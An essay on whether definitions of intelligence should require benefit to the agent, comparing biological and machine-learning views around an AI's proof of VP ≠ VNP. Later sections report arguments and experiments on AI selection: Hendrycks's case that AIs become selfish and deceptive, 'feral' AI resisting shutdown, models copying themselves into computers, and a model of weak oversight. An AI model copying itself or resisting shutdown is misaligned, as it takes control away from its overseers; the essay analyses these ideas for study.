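# Should Definitions of Intelligence Include Benefit to the Agent Itself?

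## What the two kinds of definition say

Most definitions of intelligence tie it to success, such as solving problems, reaching goals or coping with new situations, but researchers disagree about whether it matters who benefits. Some biologists and neuroscientists use an *agent-benefit definition*, under which behaviour is intelligent only if it serves the survival, reproduction, self-maintenance or welfare of the agent. Machine learning researchers usually use a *task-success definition*, under which intelligence is the ability to reach goals, regardless of who set them or who benefits. The choice matters a great deal for machines but seldom for animals, since a fox that is good at catching rabbits also eats them.

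For example, on 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the still unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are quick to check. Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

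The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from an n-by-n table of numbers. The *permanent* is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. The *determinant* is the same sum, except that half of the products carry a minus sign. Because of the minus signs, the determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Anthropic's paper proves this by showing that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This outgrows any fixed power n^c, which equals 2 raised to c times log n, because (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

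Hamza Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a version of about 73,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked the proof as the field's most important result of the year so far.

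Did producing the proof show intelligence? Anthropic and mathematicians benefited from it, but the model did not in any ordinary sense, because the theorem does not repair the model, copy it or keep it running. The paper names Claude as sole author. Such credit helps human mathematicians by bringing them jobs, salaries and the respect of colleagues, but a model receives no salary.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter, defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that standard the proof displays the model's intelligence, because the model reached a very hard goal and its work ranged over discovery, exposition and formal programming. Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, tied intelligence to decisions with "outcomes benefiting the actor" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020) and described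 machines as surrogates of human intelligence. On his view the proof displays the intelligence of the people who built and directed the model, not of the model itself. The two sides can reach these different conclusions while agreeing on all the facts about the proof.

### Goals, rewards and benefits

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them. Its *goal* is whatever objective it actively pursues. Legg and Hutter concede that something could be intelligent in the abstract without a goal, but nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence.

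A designer can build a goal into an agent, but then the agent has only that goal. Explaining a goal in words requires an agent with a good command of language. Legg and Hutter therefore borrow a method from animal training and use a *reward*, a signal of how well the agent is doing. An animal trainer gives food after the right response. A machine learning engineer gives the program a number, and training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. Food nourishes the animal as well as shaping its behavior, but the number only shapes the program's behavior, so a program can collect a great deal of reward without any benefit in the biologist's sense.

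For living things, the usual measure of benefit is *fitness*, an organism's expected success in leaving copies of its genes. In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, the robotics engineer James Albus (1991) tried to cover organisms and machines with one definition. He defined intelligence as the ability to act in ways that raise the chance of success in an uncertain environment, where success means achieving subgoals that support an ultimate goal. In both cases, the ultimate goal comes from outside the system. Designers, programmers and operators supply a machine's goal, while natural selection supplies an organism's, which is to propagate its genes. If Albus is right, an agent-benefit definition cannot rest on the idea that animals choose their ends and machines are given theirs. The remaining difference is who gains, since a swallow that catches insects feeds itself and its young, while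 a robot that welds a car body benefits the factory.

Albus's phrase "ultimate goal" can mislead, because a fox chases rabbits out of hunger, not to spread its genes. A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. If a system's final goal is to prove a theorem, proving a lemma that helps is an instrumental goal. Fitness explains why foxes get hungry, but it is not their final goal.

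Self-preservation can be basic or derived. *Basic self-preservation* means protecting one's own continuation as a final goal. The fox stays back from the cliff edge even when no other goal requires it to. *Derived self-preservation* means protecting one's continuation only because a task or another goal needs it. A delivery robot might avoid a staircase because a fall would stop it from delivering its parcel. Once it has delivered its last parcel, it no longer has a reason to avoid the staircase.

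Finally, a *tool-like system* uses its abilities to serve other people's goals and pursues none of its own between uses. A pocket calculator is a clear example. A theorem-proving model's record in mathematics does not show whether the model is tool-like too.

### Five cases

| Case | On an agent-benefit definition | On a task-success definition |
|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Intelligent in a small way: the sugar feeds the cell that does the swimming | Intelligent to a very low degree: it reaches a goal, but copes with few kinds of surroundings |
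| A thermostat | Not intelligent: the people in the room get the warmth | Barely intelligent: one goal, one kind of situation |
| A chess program | Not intelligent: winning does nothing for the program | Excellent at chess, but low overall if the definition demands a wide range of tasks |
| A theorem-proving model | Not intelligent in its own right: its makers and users gain | Highly intelligent: it reaches goals that defeated experts for decades |
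| A person who dies saving a stranger | Not an intelligent act if benefit means survival or reproduction; perhaps intelligent if benefit takes in what the person cares about | Intelligent, if the person judged the situation well and the rescue worked |

Lee accepts that single cells can be intelligent. *Defining intelligence* (2023), the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's report of a talk by Lee, gives the example of *Lacrymaria*, a single-celled organism that hunts without a nervous system. Legg and Hutter joke that if survival or the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. This is an objection to using fitness directly as a score. It is weaker against Lee, whose book, in a passage quoted by The Next Web (2021), proposes to compare life forms by whether they replicate through solving more complex problems in a broader range of environments. On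 this reading, the agent-benefit definition is a task-success definition restricted to systems that benefit from their own problem-solving, and it ranks them by the difficulty of the problems and the range of environments.

Task-success definitions have their own oddity, since they count even a thermostat as slightly intelligent. Albus did not mind this. He thought a useful definition should cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could ever build, with degrees of intelligence instead of a sharp boundary.

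Definitions based on task success disagree about how intelligent a chess program is. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) consider Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Their measure adds up an agent's performance across a huge range of environments, and Deep Blue does well in only one, so its total is very low. A definition that doesn't require success across many environments would rank Deep Blue near the top.

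A swimmer who dies attempting a rescue is an awkward case for agent-benefit definitions. A defender can accept that the act was brave but not intelligent, which is reasonable because people generally distinguish intelligence from goodness. Or the defender can apply the definition to abilities rather than single acts. The swimmer's judgement of currents may have benefited them for thirty years, so it could still count as intelligent despite one fatal use.

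Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen also allows that someone who values a thing more than their own life can act intelligently by serving it, and mentions people who harm themselves for their family, religion or country. The rescuer can therefore count as intelligent, but only because the meaning of "benefit" has widened to include whatever the agent values. Benefiting in this sense is very close to reaching a goal, so Chen's definition differs from a task-success definition only in requiring that the values be the agent's own.

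A definition that requires benefit to the agent does not by itself exclude machines. Chen finds no ingredient of intelligence that only living things could have, and Lee would accept an artificial system that could physically replicate itself. The theorem-proving model fails Lee's test because of who benefits from its work, and a machine made of the same materials could pass.

### What a definition is for

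More facts about the theorem-proving model would not settle which definition is better. Chen takes a method for such disputes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Carnap asked whether a replacement is more satisfactory than its rivals, because he thought it made little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. He proposed four criteria: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. A concept can do better on one criterion and worse on another. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, that excludes aquatic mammals. The new concept is less similar to the everyday one but far more fruitful for zoology.

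Whether a definition is satisfactory depends on its purpose, and one purpose is to report how people use a word. Chen argues for a benefit condition on the grounds that most people do not call weather forecasting systems intelligent, even though these systems predict the future. The observation is plausible but gives weak support, because Chen offers no survey and people might withhold the word simply because a forecasting system does only one thing. Usage also counts against the stricter versions of the condition, since few people would need to know whether the rescuer survived to decide whether the plan was clever.

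Another job of a definition is to fix a measurement, so that different observers give the same system the same score. This is easier with task-success definitions, because once the tasks are set, observers can count the successes. Benefit to the agent is harder to measure. Biologists can count a bacterium's descendants, but there is no equivalent quantity for a model that has no descendants. Even among animals, observers can disagree about benefit. Chen's example is an animal licking its wound. Someone who believes that licking speeds healing will call the behaviour intelligent, and someone who believes that it causes infection will not. Chen accepts this subjectivity as part of the everyday concept, but anyone who wants a measurement has less reason to accept it.

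A definition can also pick out something that explains behaviour, and the benefit condition is most useful here. The bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors that did so left more descendants, so the benefit is part of the reason the ability exists. Benefit to the model doesn't explain its proof of VP ≠ VNP in this way, because people trained the model and wanted the theorem. A concept that includes the bacterium and the fox but not the model therefore marks a real difference in where behaviour comes from.

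Whether a definition of intelligence should include benefit to the agent therefore depends on whether the condition makes the definition work better or worse for a stated purpose. The answer may differ from one purpose to another. One of Carnap's examples suggests that intelligence may not have the single universal definition Chen hopes for. Scholars who argued about the meaning of "probability" had two concepts in mind: the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, and an event's long-run relative frequency. Carnap held that no broader concept covers both, and that anyone who discusses probability has to specify which one they mean. "Intelligence" may also refer to separate concepts that no broader one covers.

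### Seventy-one definitions

Both kinds of definition are older than the present argument about AI. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

The psychologist Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as the abilities necessary for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". Another psychologist, L. L. Thurstone, required that behaviour be "to the advantage of the individual as a social animal". Two of the founders of AI defined intelligence by task success instead. John McCarthy called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems.

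The two kinds of definition do not divide neatly by profession. Kevin Warwick, whom Legg and Hutter list with the AI researchers, wrote of the mental ability to sustain successful life. The psychologist J. P. Das wrote of planning one's behaviour "with an end in view", without specifying whose end. The definition by Robert Sternberg, also a psychologist, falls between the two kinds. He wrote of "achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", where the goal can be anything as long as it is the person's own. Howard Gardner's definition concerns problems and products that a culture values, so success depends on the culture's standards rather than the agent's.

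The 18 entries from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups are the best evidence in the collection about ordinary usage, and none mentions survival or reproduction. Several mention adapting to the environment, which a biologist may take to mean fitness but an ordinary reader will probably take to mean only flexibility. A line in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, about the ability to "profit from experience" is the closest to a benefit condition.

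Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition is objectively correct, but they believe that many of the 71 have the same meaning in different words, and they offer their own definition as the common core. In *Universal Intelligence* they read even Anastasi's definition as a "success" definition like theirs. Survival can be a goal, so an agent that is good at surviving is good at reaching at least one goal. But many goals bring the agent no benefit, so a definition that covers every goal drops Anastasi and Thurstone's condition that the agent must benefit.

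Scientists who study animals do not all define intelligence by benefit either. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarised a meeting of researchers who work on species from flies and octopuses to crows and macaques. They found no agreed definition of intelligence. They reprinted a selection of definitions from the 2007 collection, without Anastasi's or Thurstone's, and adopted Legg and Hutter's, which is based on success at tasks, for the sake of coherence. They use benefit to the animal, such as finding food, avoiding predators and surviving in a particular habitat, to explain why each species has the abilities it has.

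## Intelligence as serving survival and reproduction

Daeyeol Lee goes further than the researchers at that meeting and includes survival and reproduction in the definition itself. His book *Birth of Intelligence* (2020), as quoted by The Next Web, defines intelligence as life's ability to solve complex problems in a variety of environments "for its self-replication". In a November 2023 talk reported by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, he said that most people agree intelligence is the ability to solve complex problems in an uncertain and changing environment, and that he adds only "for the purpose of life".

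Lee does not seem to have returned to the subject publicly in 2025 or 2026, so his argument predates the theorem-proving models. Most of it would still hold, because he never argued that machines are bad at solving problems. In his 2020 interview with Johns Hopkins Medicine, he granted that AI was steadily overtaking people in single domains such as Go and poker.

### Who picks the problem?

Lee defends the extra words by asking who decides which solution is good and who picks the problem. Counting the leaves on a tree is hard, but no one would call an animal intelligent for spending its life doing it. Lee uses replication to answer both questions. The problems that matter are those that hinder an organism's replication, and the better of two solutions is the one that leads to faster replication. Without this standard, he thinks, there is no objective way to tell whether a solution is intelligent.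 He compares this to judging flight. A plane flies farther and carries more than a hummingbird, but the hummingbird copes better with changing conditions, so which flies better depends on the measure.

This overstates the difficulty, because once somebody has set a problem, there is often an objective test of the solution. Lean checked the proof of VP ≠ VNP, and the result would be the same whether or not anyone left more descendants because of it. Lean cannot show that the problem was worth solving. Lee has a point here, since the problem mattered only because Valiant posed it and other mathematicians cared. But that shows only that a machine's problems come from people. Natural selection is the obvious place to look for a standard for a fox or a bacterium, because there is nobody to ask, but for a machine we can ask the people who set its problems.

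Lee also uses replication to decide whose intelligence a behaviour displays. His example is *Leucochloridium paradoxum*, a parasitic worm that lives in snails but needs a bird host to reproduce. Infected snails tend to sit in exposed, sunlit places where birds easily find and eat them. This harms the snail but helps the worm reproduce, so Lee credits the worm with the intelligence. His verdict on AI rests on the same reasoning, because people write the code and the machine does not act in its own interest.

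The worm both gains from its behaviour and causes it. Gain alone would not be enough, since an oak gains when a squirrel buries acorns and forgets some of them, but nobody credits the oak with the squirrel's skill at hiding food. Lee's verdict on AI therefore has to rest partly on where the behaviour comes from, and the comparison with the worm is weaker on that point. Anthropic's staff built the model and wanted the theorem, but they did not know the proof until the model found it. Crediting them with the proof correctly identifies who wanted it but ignores that the model worked out the steps.

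### Genes, brains and machines

Lee's verdict on AI is part of a broader account that draws on *principal-agent theory* from economics. The theory studies what happens when one party, the *principal*, relies on another, the *agent*, whose interests may differ from its own. The usual example is a shareholder relying on a manager. Lee applies the theory to genes and brains. Natural selection shapes organisms as if genes were pursuing their own replication, although genes don't want anything.

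On this account, genes directly fix the responses of plants and single cells. A shoot turns towards light, for example, and changing that response takes generations. An animal often has to cope with something new within its own lifetime, so it has a brain that learns which actions bring rewards. This creates a conflict of interest, because a brain can pursue rewards that do nothing for the genes, as in addiction. The conflict is limited because brains that prevent their own genes from replicating disappear over the generations. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, similarly describes the human mind as piloting a mortal body towards chances to replicate its genes.

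Lee places AI next in a chain in which brains serve genes and machines serve people by doing what brains do slowly or cannot do. He therefore calls AI a surrogate of human intelligence. Present-day AI falls short of true intelligence, he writes, "because it is designed to solve the problems chosen by humans". In his view, a truly intelligent machine would have its own goals and seek solutions for its own sake.

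One step in Lee's argument is weak. He says that a brain works for another principal, its genes, and cannot copy itself, yet he finds the most impressive intelligence in brains. If serving people disqualifies the theorem-proving model, serving genes should disqualify the brain too. His best answer is that brains and genes share a fate. A brain that finds food keeps the body alive, and the body passes on the genes that build the next brain. Proving a theorem does not build the next model in this way, but it may help bring the next model about, because companies copy and develop the models that do well. The dispute about natural selection among AI systems, discussed below, is about how closely this resembles the brain's case.

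Lee thinks language evolved from *coordination games*, in which two players both do best by making the same choice, like friends who have lost each other in a city and must each guess where the other will go. He argued in 2023 that AI does not comprehend language because it has no self-interest to maximise and so cannot play these games. His claim that AI cannot play them now looks wrong, because playing requires only a score to raise, whether or not the score benefits the player. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Tian in which two AI agents used shared guidance to coordinate their prices.

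### Plants and the number of seeds

Anthony Trewavas, a plant biologist at the University of Edinburgh, reaches a definition close to Lee's from a different starting point. In *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants*, Trewavas (2016) begins with what the definitions collected by Legg and Hutter have in common, then specifies a plant's goal as fitness, with the number of seeds as a proxy. Plants that deal with competition and stress faster, more reliably or with fewer resources are fitter, "and on this basis are more intelligent".

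The common core of the 70 or so definitions Trewavas cites does not require the goal to be fitness, so fitness is his own choice of goal.

His case that plants choose at all is better than many readers will expect. The cambium, a layer of growing tissue inside stems and roots, gives productive branches more vessels and cuts off the supply to very poor ones, which then die. The Venus flytrap closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within 20 seconds, and starts to release digestive enzymes only after five touches. If an experimenter sets it off with a needle, it reopens within a day.

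Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defends the zoologist David Stenhouse's 1974 definition of intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual". "Adaptive" here means raising the probability of survival in the wild. His main example is *Polygonum cespitosum*, a small flowering plant that Sonia Sultan grew from inbred lines under different conditions. In dry soil the seedlings grew far more root and much less shoot. In shade they grew leaves with a much larger area. Trewavas calls both responses intelligent, along with a zebra's flight from a lion and an amoeba's ability to tell an edible cyst from a grain of sand. He dismisses IQ as a measure of scholastic aptitude that applies to only one species.

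The 2026 definition improves on counting seeds because it requires behaviour that varies within a lifetime. Thorns raise a plant's chance of survival, but a plant that grows the same thorns whatever happens has not assessed anything. Trewavas then partly undoes this improvement by calling the dominance of plants on Earth a good measure of their "intelligent capability". Plants are abundant largely because they live on light, which he noted in 2016 is available almost everywhere, so their dominance reflects a good food supply as well as good decisions.

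Trewavas reports that some critics find the word "intelligence" too subjective for plants, and that others object to borrowing a definition from zoology. He replies that definitions of intelligence are uniform enough to remove the controversy. The collection he relied on in 2016 does not support this, since many of its entries never mention survival. His examples do establish the narrower claim that a plant can weigh several signals and change its behavior without nerve cells.

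### Are bacteria cleverer than people?

Legg and Hutter's joke about bacteria also applies to cattle. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cows owe their share to farmers, and nobody would call them cleverer than wolves for having a larger one.

Lee's proposal to compare life forms by the problems they solve in order to replicate handles both the cow, whose numbers come from the farmer's problem-solving, and the bacterium, whose problems are simple. This gives sensible answers, but it weakens his main argument. Replication was attractive because anyone can check its rate, which made it an objective standard, and bacteria score highest on that standard. To avoid this result, Lee has to judge how complex a problem is and how different two environments are. Replication does not supply those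 judgements, so someone has to choose how to weight them, much as someone had to choose the problem.

The two weights, range and complexity, can also favor different species. Trewavas mentions tardigrades, tiny animals that withstand freezing and the vacuum of space. A crow tolerates a much narrower range of conditions but solves harder problems. Lee does not say how to weigh range against complexity, and in 2020 he said that it was misleading and meaningless to rank species on a single scale, or to ask whether cats are smarter than dogs. That is reasonable if intelligence has many dimensions, but it means that his standard often leaves comparisons between species undecided.

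### What intelligence evolved for

Another objection is that Lee confuses the reason intelligence evolved with what intelligence is. Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, tells nearly the same evolutionary story as Lee. Animals needed to survive and to reproduce better than their competitors. Teeth and speed helped, and intelligence helped animals choose better when and how to use them. But Grisogono defines intelligence as the ability to produce effective solutions to complex problems, meaning problems that random trial and error is unlikely to solve. Her definition does not mention benefit to the solver, and it covers machines. So a person can accept Lee's account of how intelligence evolved and still reject his definition.

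*Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* distinguishes four ways biologists use the word "function": what a part does, its role in a larger system, the advantage it brings, and the effect for which natural selection favoured it. It finds the first three most useful for studying abilities such as anticipation and decision-making in microbes. By looking at what a microbe does, a biologist can find out whether it anticipates a change in its surroundings. Why the ability evolved and whether it still helps the microbe are separate questions.

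Lee's best defence is that we can call something a mistake only if it fails to serve a purpose. When a flytrap closes on a needle, no designer's intention has failed, but something has gone wrong because closing on a needle, unlike closing on an insect, does not feed the plant. Without that benefit, the trap would just be a leaf that moves when touched. If this is right, a definition of intelligence for organisms has to mention their survival and reproduction, or some other good of theirs. But it does not follow that every purpose must be of this kind, since a chess program that gives away its queen has also made a mistake, by the standard its programmers set.

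### Who controls the copying

Lee writes that people will remain the principal as long as computers "do not physically reproduce themselves", and he draws a reassuring conclusion about AI risk from this. If computers do start to reproduce, he says, people will notice, because machines will begin to outcompete them for the energy and materials that repair and replication require.

William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, argues in *A New Form Of Life* (2026) that AI systems already reproduce, vary, undergo selection and draw energy from their surroundings, and that this makes them alive. One objection is that they depend on hardware that people build and power. Haseltine answers that all life depends on its surroundings. The genome of a virus, for example, does nothing on its own, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to copy it.

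Lee cannot object that AI needs help to reproduce, because the parasitic worm in his own example needs a snail and a bird. A better objection is that a virus starts its own copying, while a company's staff decide whether to copy a model. If that objection is right, Lee's condition should be about who controls the copying, and "physically" matters less than he suggests.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among people is enough to put AI under natural selection. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, that the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit it. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, explains that AI meets these conditions because models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini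 differ from one another, each new version descends from earlier ones, and the market keeps the successful models and drops the rest.

Hendrycks concluded that AI will tend to become selfish. Natural selection usually favours organisms that look after themselves, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can return favours. He doubted that such circumstances would exist between people and far more capable machines. He also expected companies and governments that want to beat their rivals to hand more decisions to AI and adopt whichever agents work best, and he thought those agents would be deceptive and hungry for power. If he is right, AI could acquire basic self-preservation without anyone intending it.

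Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, philosophers at Ghent and Groningen, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs friendly and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad sense of "natural selection", which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. They call AI *domesticated* because people control its reproduction by deciding which systems to develop and release.

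Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the organism. This distinction matters for defining intelligence because an ability spreads under natural selection when it helps its owner leave descendants, but under a breeder when the breeder likes it. A line of AI models could therefore become steadily more capable over many generations of real selection, while the benefit that explains its abilities went to people.

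Selection among rival products is also only part of what shapes a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. No model reproduces during this process. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because people select AI for usefulness, they should expect it to flatter and submit to them rather than dominate them. The danger, it argues, is that a chatbot will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

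Hendrycks's point about competition still needs an answer, because a breeder under pressure may not breed carefully. Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. They concede that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and that its makers understand it less well, but reply that breeders did not understand genes either. They add that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous. That example supports Hendrycks's argument at least as much as theirs. Passengers hear about crashes, whereas a harmful trait that a model shows only in rare circumstances could go undetected in every test and spread.

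Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for lethality and keep complete control of which systems it copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if control failed. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, they would have *gone feral*, like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. After many generations, the two philosophers would expect these systems to try to preserve themselves and resist people who try to switch them off. They also describe a third case, in which capable AI systems plan their own successors. There would be no blind selection to make these systems selfish, but people would no longer be the principal in Lee's sense.

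### Selection among AI systems in 2026

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how close this is. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in PNAS in April that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, where selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry finds the distinction useful and equates it with his own contrast between domesticated and feral AI, but he thinks the three researchers overstate how near the ecosystem scenario is.

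In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can fail too. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare and catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which language models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They accept that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but the experiments still matter for Lee's condition. None of these systems built a computer, so they did not physically reproduce, but AI could go feral using computers that people have already built.

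Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection among AI agents by running populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to a model before a task. In each round, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, involving products of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a top-five earner's.

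The researchers set up one market that fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another that had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that the agent wrote. At the start, agents in the second market wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
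|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The bottom row shows populations in which the program removed agents at random. The changes in that row were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording prompts may by itself lead to longer and more accurate answers. Selection in the token market outweighed any such effect. Agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. In eight of the ten runs of that market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

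The experiment shows that people can set a simple rule and breed a trait that is not part of the rule, which is a problem for anyone who relies on domestication to keep AI as people want it. It does not show selfishness evolving. No agent could have been scheming to survive, because none knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

The experiment also shows that the two kinds of definition can lead to different judgments. In the token market, prompts were copied for producing brief wrong answers. If replication is the standard for a good solution, those answers were good solutions, and the prompts that produced accurate arithmetic failed. Lee could fairly reply that a script did the copying, so nothing here replicated itself. But the case against AI would then depend entirely on who controls the copying, which could change without any change in how well a system solves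 problems.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a simple model of what such control has to achieve. Suppose an AI instance would leave *m* copies by default. An aligned instance loses a fraction *c* of these by serving people, leaving *m*(1 − *c*). People restrict the copying of self-directed instances, which lose a fraction π and leave *m*(1 − π). If people can always tell the two apart, aligned AI spreads faster whenever π is greater than *c*. If *c* is 10% and π is 30%, aligned instances leave 0.9*m* copies and self-directed ones leave 0.7*m*. But if people catch only one self-directed instance in three, the average penalty falls to 10% and the advantage disappears. Wrongly penalising aligned instances slows their spread further.

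For now, people hold this control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will decide, at least initially, which AI systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow, even as AI does more of the work of designing its successors. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Lee's condition is such a threshold, but it is set too late, because software could be copying itself without anyone's permission long before computers physically reproduce themselves.

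## Intelligence as the activity of a system that maintains itself

Lee bases an organism's goals on what helps it replicate, whereas the *enactive approach*, a research programme in cognitive science, bases them on what currently keeps the organism alive. The two accounts usually agree, because an animal has to stay alive to breed, but they can differ. Mules are almost always sterile, so finding water keeps a mule alive but does not help it replicate. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies, so the journey helps it replicate but not survive. On the enactive view, the mule has goals in the full sense, and would have them even if a chemist had just assembled it. The salmon's journey is harder to explain on this view.

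### From self-production to need

The approach grew out of work in the early 1970s by two Chileans, the biologist Humberto Maturana and the neuroscientist Francisco Varela. They coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making", to describe the organisation of a system, such as a cell, whose processes produce the parts and boundary that keep those processes going. Unlike a car factory, which relies on other firms to build its walls and robots, a cell uses the sugar it takes in to build its own parts. Its reactions make the enzymes that speed up those reactions. They also make the membrane, without which the enzymes would drift away and the reactions would stop.

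At first Maturana and Varela denied that this gave cells any purposes, which they thought belonged only to an observer's description. Maturana kept that view, and *Living systems* compares his approach with the enactive one on this point. Varela changed his mind. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, proposed that autopoiesis does involve purpose, as Barrett recounts in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*.

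Jonas started from metabolism. A stone goes on existing as long as nothing disturbs it. An organism continually loses material and exists only by actively replacing it, so it needs things from outside, which a stone does not. In a 1968 essay that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote in *Defining Agency* (2009), Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, saw that autopoiesis alone cannot explain why one living state is worse than another. A cell either has autopoiesis or is dead, and a starving cell has it just as much as a well-fed one. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) therefore added a further requirement, *adaptivity*. A system's *viability* is the range of internal conditions within which it continues to exist as that system. The system has adaptivity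 if it detects that it is drifting towards the edge of this range and acts to turn back before it gets there.

A candle flame shows why the addition matters. The flame's heat vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat, so the flame helps sustain the process it depends on. But when the wax runs low, the flame does nothing to keep itself from going out.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

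The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It compares the sugar level now with the level a few seconds ago, and tumbles sooner if the level is falling but keeps going if it is rising. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, and the cell gradually moves to where there is more. It does this without any notion of place. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, from the cell's point of view its environment is just one quantity going up and down.

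Sugar is good for this cell only because the cell's reactions need it to keep rebuilding the membrane and enzymes. A falling sugar level is bad for the cell because those reactions will slow down and stop if the fall continues. This is true whether or not anyone wants the bacterium to live. We can therefore call a tumble a correction, and a long run in the wrong direction a mistake, without mentioning ancestors or descendants.

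*E. coli* fits this account less well than the textbook story suggests. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, whatever the state of its metabolism. So the cell is following a signal that usually led its ancestors to food, not detecting that it is about to starve. This is Lee's kind of explanation rather than Di Paolo's. Barandiaran and colleagues' clear case of agency is a bacterium whose metabolism does steer its swimming, as happens in some species. They leave open what to say about reflexes that help an organism but work independently of the rest of it, a question that also applies to a great deal of animal behaviour.

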